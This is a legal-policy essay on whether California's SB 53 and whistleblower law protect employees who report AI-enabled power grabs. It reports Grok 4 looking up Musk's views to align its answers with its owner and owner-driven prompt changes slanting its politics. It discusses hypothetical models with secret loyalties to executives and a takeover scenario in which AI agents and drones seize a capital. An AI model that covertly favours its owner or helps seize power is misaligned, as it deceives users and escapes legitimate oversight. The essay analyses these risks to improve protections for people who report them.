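In May, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said someone had bypassed its review of changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot. The Decoder reports that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee. After the May incident, the company promised to publish its prompts and prevent individual employees from changing them without approval.

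Other changes followed complaints from Musk. In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Fortune (2025) reported that by early July, xAI had instructed Grok to assume that some media information is biased. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes another new instruction, not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok then named low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's, according to *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (Here & Now, 2025).

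The New York Times tested the effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A business version of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers. The test is good evidence that the prompts shifted Grok's politics, but it shows that an owner's control through prompts is imprecise. It didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

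Two other episodes that July looked similar but may have had other causes. Grok praised Hitler after a software update that was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that the update had brought back old instructions by mistake. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reports that users then noticed the new Grok 4 searching for Musk's views on controversial subjects, even when nobody had mentioned him. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

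Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in denying that anyone had planned the behavior. Still, they are credible enough to give employees reason for caution when a model favors its owner. The company's leaders may have ordered it, but a rogue colleague, a software error or the model's own reasoning could produce the same answers.

SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so none of this could have breached it. If it happened today, neither employee would have firm protection. A political slant doesn't create a catastrophic risk, and a system prompt isn't part of a model's weights, so a rule on changes to weights wouldn't apply. In its 2026 framework, xAI names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks but describes specific measures only for the other three. The framework has no rule on political neutrality or on who may edit a prompt. It lists system prompts among its safeguards against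 harmful requests, so an engineer might be protected for reporting an edit that removed safety instructions from the prompt.

Rules against unauthorized changes also don't constrain an owner who has the power to approve changes. An employee who edits a prompt without approval breaks such a rule, but the same edit could later become company policy if the owner approves it.

An engineer who could not report the slant could still report a failure to publish required information about a new model. The Journal noted that xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, the technical account that AI companies usually publish with a new model. A frontier developer that launched a new frontier model today without publishing the information required in a transparency report would violate the Act.

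The remaining argument is that the company misled consumers. According to The Decoder, xAI describes Grok as committed to "political neutrality". If the company was adjusting answers to suit its owner, either employee could report that description as misleading. The company would reply that it publishes its prompts and that the claim is too vague to deceive anyone. The general-law ground is therefore arguable but weak, and it would disappear if the company openly advertised a chatbot that shares its owner's politics.

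### Case 7: reshaping the board by lawful votes

A founder asks a model which shareholders to win over, which directors might retire and whom to nominate in their place. Over two years, shareholders elect a board that will never remove the founder. The founder doesn't lie to anyone and uses a model that any customer can buy.

Neither employee is protected. The votes endanger no one, the framework doesn't cover board elections, and shareholders are free to elect directors who admire the founder.

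A court might still stop some maneuvers that look lawful. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), a company's management moved its annual meeting to an earlier date, which the law allowed, leaving rival shareholders less time to campaign. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that this was inequitable even though it was legally possible. But the ruling rests on judge-made law, which section 1102.5 probably doesn't cover, so an employee could correctly report that the founder had done the same thing and still have no protection.

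Suppose instead that the company is listed and, when asking shareholders for their votes, tells them that its candidates are independent, although the candidates have secretly promised to keep the founder. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids materially false or misleading statements in such requests. Both employees could then report a violation on the general-law ground.

### What the unprotected reports have in common

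A covered employee can use any of the three grounds in this table, while the assistant can use only the last:

| Case | Danger ground | Transparency ground | General-law ground | Change that would reverse the main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret loyalty, against a published rule | Arguable | Protected | Protected | The rule appears only in a voluntary policy |
| 2. Exclusive model, used for lawful politics | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Executives skip a required review |
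| 3. Attack on a regulator, $400 million loss | Unprotected | Arguable | Protected | The regulator agreed to the intrusion |
| 3. The same attack, $1.2 billion loss | Arguable | Arguable | Protected | The regulator agreed to the intrusion |
| 4. Pathogen design, to coerce a government | Protected | Arguable | Protected | The request was part of an approved test |
| 5. Loyal model under a federal contract | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | The contract lawfully discloses whom the model obeys |
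| 6. Chatbot with its owner's politics | Unprotected | Unprotected | Arguable | The company advertises the slant |
| 7. Board reshaped by lawful votes | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | The company misleads shareholders about its candidates |

In all seven cases, if the engineer is protected, the assistant is too. The danger ground would protect the engineer but not the assistant only when a plan creates a catastrophic risk without breaking any law, and most ways of killing more than 50 people are crimes. The ground therefore adds less protection for reports of a power grab than its position as the first of SB 53's protections might suggest. It still helps an engineer who must attach trade secrets to a report, or who discovers a danger before anyone has committed a crime.

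In cases 2 and 7, the conduct is lawful, people direct it, the likely harm is below SB 53's thresholds, no rule in the framework forbids it, and nobody makes a false statement that the Act covers. No ground protects a report about conduct with all five features.

A report can also be unprotected when some of these features are missing. Suppose a state's hospitals depend on an AI company's model, and their contracts let the company end its service without notice. The chief executive threatens to do so unless the governor vetoes a bill, and a sudden shutdown could kill more than 50 patients. The harm is large enough for SB 53, but the model would not be doing any of the things on the law's list. The threat might not be extortion either, because California's definition covers threats of "unlawful injury" and a few others, such as threats to expose a secret. If no other law applied, an employee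 who reported the threat could be unprotected.

Strictly, the unprotected reports are those about conduct that breaks no law, including the Act, and creates no danger of the kind SB 53 covers. The five features are a useful checklist because an employee can look for a fact that removes one of them, such as a skipped review or a false statement to a customer.

Protection depends on what an employee reasonably believes, so someone who sees only the lawful part of a criminal plan may not be protected.

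### Whether a real power grab always breaks some law

One objection is that the unprotected class hardly matters, because anyone who seizes power will break a law along the way. History gives this some support. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which military or other elites used or threatened force. Secret plans also tend to require lies, and lying to investors, customers or the government is often illegal. One illegal step is enough for the general-law ground, and Cases 1, 3 and 4 each include one.

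But people can also take power without force. Forethought distinguishes coups from backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove checks and balances. It also says that some acts that could enable a coup, such as inserting secret loyalties, "aren't technically illegal" in themselves. Advanced AI could make it easier to take power lawfully, because a leader could ask it for a plan in which every step is legal. Taking control of a company can be even easier, since shareholders may lawfully give one person nearly all the power.

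The objection is weakest at the start of a plan. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research and then other work, until it has replaced all of its employees. It earns enormous sums and builds factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones, which attack officials and take over the capital. The earlier steps could all be lawful, and the first obvious crime comes after the last employee has left.

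That scenario is imaginary, and a real company that grew so fast would probably break some regulation before then. An employee could report a missing factory permit and be protected, but that protection would probably not cover a warning about what the factory was for.

The wording of both laws makes early reports harder to protect. The transparency ground requires that the developer "has violated" the Act, and section 1102.5 covers information that "discloses a violation" of the law. A company could argue that a crime planned for next year isn't a violation yet. Conspiracy law partly solves this problem, because two executives who agree to hack a regulator commit a crime under California law as soon as one of them takes a step toward doing it. But an executive who uses only AI agents has no human to conspire with, and an attempt requires more than preparation, so replacing human accomplices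 with AI can delay the first crime.

The danger ground allows for future harm, but an employee who notices the first signs of a plan can rarely describe a danger specific and large enough to qualify. A warning is most useful at that stage, while directors can still restrict access to the model and agencies can still refuse to buy it. By the time agents attack a regulator or drones surround a government building, a report may be more useful to prosecutors than to anyone trying to stop the plan.

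There is good reason to be cautious about protecting early reports. Most executives who restrict access to a model or look for allies on the board aren't plotting anything, and a company needs to be able to discipline an employee who sends its confidential plans to officials because of a vague suspicion. The law could therefore reasonably require strong evidence of what the leaders intend, but at present even strong evidence may not protect the employee. If the founder in Case 7 wrote, "After the next vote, nobody will be able to remove me, whatever I do with the models," and the assistant sent that message to the Attorney General, the founder could probably dismiss the assistant for it.

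## What wording would protect these reports

California legislators considered broader protection for AI whistleblowers than they enacted. The discarded drafts would have protected some reports of a power grab that current law does not, but protecting reports about lawful conduct would require wording that no draft contained.

### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

SB 53 followed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Senator Wiener that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have let an employee tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", even if the employer had broken no law. The bill listed harm from weapons of mass destruction, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and from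 crimes by models acting with "limited" human oversight, plus a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

This version came closest to covering a bloodless seizure of power. A lawyer could have argued that secretly taking control of a state's government gravely harms public security. The company would have replied that courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and those items all involved mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The employee would have had a respectable argument if the leaders were taking over a state, but almost none if they were only taking over their own company.

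SB 1047 would also have helped an employee who discovered a secret loyalty. It would have required developers to guard their models against misuse and unsafe modification and to follow their safety protocols as written, and the employee could have reported a failure to do either.

The main changes between that bill and the final one were these:

| Version | Harm | Must it come from one event? | Who could report |
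|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or a comparably grave harm | No | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks |
| SB 53, 27 March 2025 | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | No | The same groups |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | The same amounts | One "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | All employees, and contractors who worked on catastrophic risk |
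| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, not counting lost equity value | One incident | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

The bill's text of 27 March 2025 had no catch-all, but it could have covered a takeover that caused large financial losses and no injuries. Suppose AI agents acting with little human intervention defraud a company's shareholders of voting shares worth $1.1 billion. Shares are a right in property, and the March text neither excluded equity nor required the employee to show a danger to public health or safety. Under the final law, the employee could lose on the equity exclusion or on the public-safety test.

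The July text would have been more useful to an employee reporting a plan carried out slowly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the harm could come from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so an employee could have counted together five attacks that one executive ordered over five months. The July text also protected a report of a catastrophic risk without also requiring a danger to public health or safety.

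By 2 September the threshold had fallen from 100 victims to 50, according to a floor analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This broadened the bill, but every other change to the danger ground in the first week of September either narrowed that ground or left its scope unchanged.

The committee's July analysis also described sharing an anonymous internal report with the officer accused in it as "prohibited". That supports the argument for an implied ban, although the March text only exempted companies from the duty to share the report with that officer. SB 1047 was clearer, because it required companies to share reports only with officers and directors whose conduct was not in question.

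### What the experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, who published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report's observation that some conduct clearly poses a risk and violates company policy without breaking any law. The report gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol. It suggests that policymakers consider protecting "a broader range" of activities, and mentions the "good faith" standard for reporting risks in fields such as cybersecurity.

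SB 53 enacted part of this recommendation. A covered employee can now report the example the experts gave, because the Act requires a large developer to follow its published framework. But the Act doesn't require a company to follow its other policies, and a good-faith belief is enough only for reports made through the internal channel. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told legislators that SB 53 mirrored the recommendation, but it was defending an earlier version that protected more people.

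Nobody appears to have proposed that the bill cover seizures of power. The committee quoted a warning about people who control powerful AI, but none of the letters it quoted from supporters and opponents addressed the subject. The nearest proposal came from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports concerned insiders. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, it objected that the March text limited the ways a harm could arise, and asked for a catch-all for any risk large enough to meet the threshold. Its example was an employee who learns that a model could cause enormous damage by mismanaging an electricity grid.

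That catch-all would protect a report about a chief executive who threatens to cut off hospitals unless a governor vetoes a bill, because only the number of patients at risk would matter. It would not protect a report about executives who use a model to win over legislators.

### The same case under other laws

We can check whether California's high thresholds are the real obstacle by comparing SB 53 with other laws. One test case is the two executives who keep their company's strongest model to themselves and use it for lawful political strategy.

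Removing California's minimum number of deaths would not help here, because the executives threaten a kind of harm that "health or safety" doesn't describe. New York's Labor Law section 740 has no such minimum. Since January 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and individual contractors who report conduct that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The executives' plan does neither. An employee might show that it threatens honest government, but the *Remba* ruling on fraudulent billing suggests that this isn't enough.

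Section 740 does have one advantage over California's section 1102.5. It defines law to include judicial decisions, and judges made much of the law on the loyalty that directors and officers owe their companies. If the two executives were using the model to advance their own political careers at the company's expense, a New York employee could argue that they were breaking that law. A Californian at a Delaware company would probably have no protection for the same report. The New York employee might still lose, because a court might read "judicial decisions" to mean only rulings against the employer itself.

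New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't change the result. The version of the bill that the Assembly committee compared with SB 53 in 2025 had its own protections for employees and contractors. New York later rewrote the law to resemble California's, and the final version appears to leave protection against retaliation to section 740. That section could protect an employee who reports a breach of the RAISE Act, but lawful lobbying doesn't breach the Act.

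Illinois follows California even more closely. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins its definition of catastrophic risk with the same words as SB 53, "a foreseeable and material risk". According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the definition covers mass casualties or property damage caused by help with weapons, autonomous attacks or a model escaping its developer's control. The Illinois Senate Democrats describe the whistleblower protection as covering "substantial public safety threats or violations of this measure", and the two executives pose no such threat.

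They may not violate the Illinois law either, at least at first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties begin a year later. If the executives skipped a review that their framework required in 2027, an employee could not yet report a breach of the Illinois framework duty.

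The three states' laws are probably similar by design. Dunne (2026) says they appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set" with shared definitions. Coordination makes compliance easier for companies, but it also means that Illinois and New York have copied a definition of catastrophic risk that leaves out power grabs.

### "National security" and "abuse of authority"

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, uses broader wording. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't enact it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

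The phrase "national security" would protect reports of some power grabs. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the US Supreme Court interpreted the phrase in a law on dismissing federal employees. The court held that it covered protecting the nation from internal subversion or foreign aggression, but not the general welfare. If a court applied that meaning to Grassley's bill, the bill would protect an employee who reported that military models secretly obey a chief executive. A covert plan to take over the federal government would be a good example of internal subversion. Lawfully persuading legislators would not count, even if the advice came from a model that nobody else could use, and neither would a founder's fight for control of a company.

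The phrase "abuse of authority" in the federal contractor statutes comes closer. If California forbade the officers and controllers of frontier developers to use their power arbitrarily for personal advantage, an employee could report the two executives for using the company's model to further their own political careers. The employee probably could not report them if the board had approved the lobbying and the company stood to benefit, because executives are supposed to use company resources in the company's interest.

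The phrase is harder to apply to a company than to a government. A civil servant's authority comes from statutes that also limit it, and a court can compare a contractor's conduct with the contract. A founder with a majority of the votes may have very few limits on their authority. The phrase would be easier to apply at a public benefit corporation, because a court could compare the founder's conduct with the company's stated purpose.

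### A duty to disclose loyalties and exclusive access

The most direct amendment would name the conduct. California could add a third ground to section 1107.1 of the Labor Code for reports of undisclosed loyalties or exclusive access. It would do better to make the concealment itself a breach of the Act, with wording such as this:

> A frontier developer shall confidentially notify the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering that (1) training or instructions cause a frontier model to favor or obey an officer, director or controller of the developer, or people acting with them, in a way the model's users do not know about; or (2) for more than 30 days, ten or fewer people have controlled all use of the developer's most capable model for purposes other than testing or securing it.

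Adding a new ground for protected reports would protect only covered employees. If the law also imposed a duty, breaking it would violate a statute, so an employee who isn't covered, such as the chief executive's assistant, could report the breach under section 1102.5. The duty could also bring the report within the federal trade-secret immunity, which doesn't cover reports of lawful conduct.

This duty would cover a secret loyalty even if only a voluntary company policy prohibited it. It would also cover the two executives with the exclusive model. They could continue their political work, but they would have to tell the Attorney General that they were keeping the model to themselves, and an employee could report them if they didn't.

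It would miss an executive who gave an eleventh person access or who relied on a model available to any customer. It would also do little about a loyalty that the company disclosed. The exemption for testing and security would be the easiest part to abuse, because companies have good reasons to restrict a new model to a few experts, and executives planning a power grab would give the same reasons. Logs of what the people with access asked the model to do would be the best evidence of whether the exemption applied.

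### A framework topic on misuse by leaders

The Legislature could also add an eleventh topic to the list that every frontier AI framework must cover. A large developer would have to describe how it prevents, detects and investigates attempts by its own leaders to use or alter its models to gain power without legitimate authority. Since the Act already requires a company to follow its framework, employees could report any breach without a change to the Labor Code.

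The company would choose the details. If it required an independent team to review the logs of executives' use of models, and two executives withheld their logs, an employee could report them even if everything in the logs was lawful. But if the company wrote only that "the chief executive will review senior staff's use of models", a chief executive who planned a power grab could easily comply with the framework.

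California could make evasion harder by copying a requirement from SB 1047. That bill required a company to state its safety rules objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. California would also have to widen SB 53's definition of a framework so that it clearly covered rules on lawful political uses.

Outside audits would also help, because someone other than an employee might notice that the executives' logs were missing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that Illinois will require independent auditors to check whether companies comply with their own frameworks. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, and New York removed one from the RAISE Act after months of industry lobbying.

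This amendment would not cover developers too small to need a framework. It also would not cover leaders who weaken the rules before acting, if they publish the change and an honest justification on time.

### A lower standard for confidential reports

A further amendment would bar employers from retaliating against an employee who confidentially gives the Attorney General information that the employee believes in good faith shows a danger or violation. Good faith requires less evidence than the usual standard of reasonable cause, which would still apply to reports to anyone else.

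This would help the security engineer whose evidence is an unexplained training run, a short access list and a message about "keeping control". If the engineer sincerely believed that the run broke the framework, the Attorney General could look for the missing approvals before the engineer had to prove anything. Illinois's SB 315 is a partial precedent. According to BillTrack50's summary, it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect "good-faith disclosures" of violations of the new law.

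*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 notable whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and found that at least 90 percent knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases, and fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40 percent of the whistleblowers. People with only fragments of evidence may therefore stay silent, which would help explain why early reports are scarce. The sample can't prove this because it came from lists of well-known cases in which the report succeeded, so it left out people who reported too little to be believed and people who never reported.

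Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause. This would be a smaller change than lowering the standard. The office could tell the engineer which record to check, and the law still wouldn't protect a report based on suspicion alone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative also wanted the law to protect these consultations, since an employee who asks for advice may already have revealed enough to get in trouble.

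A lower standard would do nothing for an employee whose evidence is good but whose subject isn't covered. The two executives could confess their whole political strategy in writing, and the report would still show neither a danger nor a violation. The table compares the proposals on four reports that have little or no protection now:

| Change | Exclusive model for lawful politics | Three ambiguous clues | Threat to cut off hospitals | Board reshaped by lawful votes |
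|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all for any large enough harm | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Abuse of authority" ground | If the executives seek personal advantage | No | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Duty to disclose loyalties and exclusive access | Yes, if undisclosed | Only with more facts | No | No |
| Framework topic on leaders' misuse | If they break a rule | Only with more facts | If the framework forbids it | No |
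| Good faith for confidential reports | No | Yes, if the engineer sincerely believes there is a danger or violation | No | No |

### The case against widening

Business groups thought that even SB 53 went too far. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that whistleblower laws are tied to illegal acts so that employers and employees can tell which reports are protected. They added that in research, people may disagree significantly about what counts as a risk. Chamber of Progress, another industry association, complained that vague definitions leave room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators".

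Their letter overstated what existing law protects by claiming that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety. That Act is about fraud and securities violations. But the argument for clear lines is sound, and it is stronger for power than for physical danger. People can usually agree on whether an explosion would kill someone, but they are much less likely to agree on whether a chief executive has too much influence over a governor.

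Protecting reports of "illegitimate influence" would invite political accusations. An employee who dislikes a company's position on immigration could report its lobbying, and a manager might then hesitate to discipline that employee for unrelated misconduct. California's Attorney General, an elected politician, might receive confidential details of a campaign against their own party. Companies could also object that the state was using their employees to monitor political activity that the First Amendment protects.

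The best reply is to leave politics out of the wording. The proposed duty would require a company to disclose who controls a model and whether it has hidden that control, but not which candidate its executives support. The same rule would apply if they used the model to choose stocks. Some constitutional doubt would remain, because a company could still argue that reporting its purposes reveals its political plans. California could reduce the problem by requiring the company to report only the access restriction at first, and more only if the Attorney General found signs of a violation.

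A more ordinary objection is that reports could expose trade secrets. A list of who can use an unreleased model could help a spy choose targets, and the business groups warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might obtain sensitive reports from the state. A wider law could extend SB 53's public-records exemption to reports from other employees, and protect employees only when they share files needed to support the allegation. Reports could still be stolen from the state, so an employee should be able to give the facts first and let investigators request the model's technical details.

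The state would also need people who could assess the reports. According to the committee's floor analysis, when the Attorney General was due to run SB 53's incident-reporting system, the Department of Justice estimated that it needed eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it couldn't absorb the cost. The Legislature later gave that system to Cal OES, so the estimate is only a rough guide. The AI Whistleblower Initiative doubted that reports would overwhelm the state, because only hundreds or low thousands of people would likely be in a position to make them. A good-faith standard for every employee would bring in more reports, many of them mistaken.

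There is also a political argument for leaving the law alone. A narrow law that protects some employees helps them more than a broad one that the governor vetoes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, has defended the final law as a balance. The AI Whistleblower Initiative supported even the March text as it stood, while observing that its drafters seemed to be trying to minimize objections.

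But in the passages of his SB 1047 veto message that the committee quoted, Newsom objected to regulating models by their size and cost, and didn't mention whistleblowers. The 2025 compromise was also about catastrophes, so it doesn't show that legislators considered protecting reports of a power grab and decided against it. The politics have also changed. Illinois has since gone beyond SB 53 by requiring audits, and even OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law.

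Any amendment should leave some accurate reports unprotected. For example, a founder may gain far too much power by openly winning shareholders' votes with the help of a model that anyone can buy. A law that protected an employee for reporting this to the state would also have to protect complaints about almost any successful campaign for control of a company. If the Legislature thinks founders can entrench themselves too easily, it would do better to change the rules on voting shares and then protect employees who report violations.
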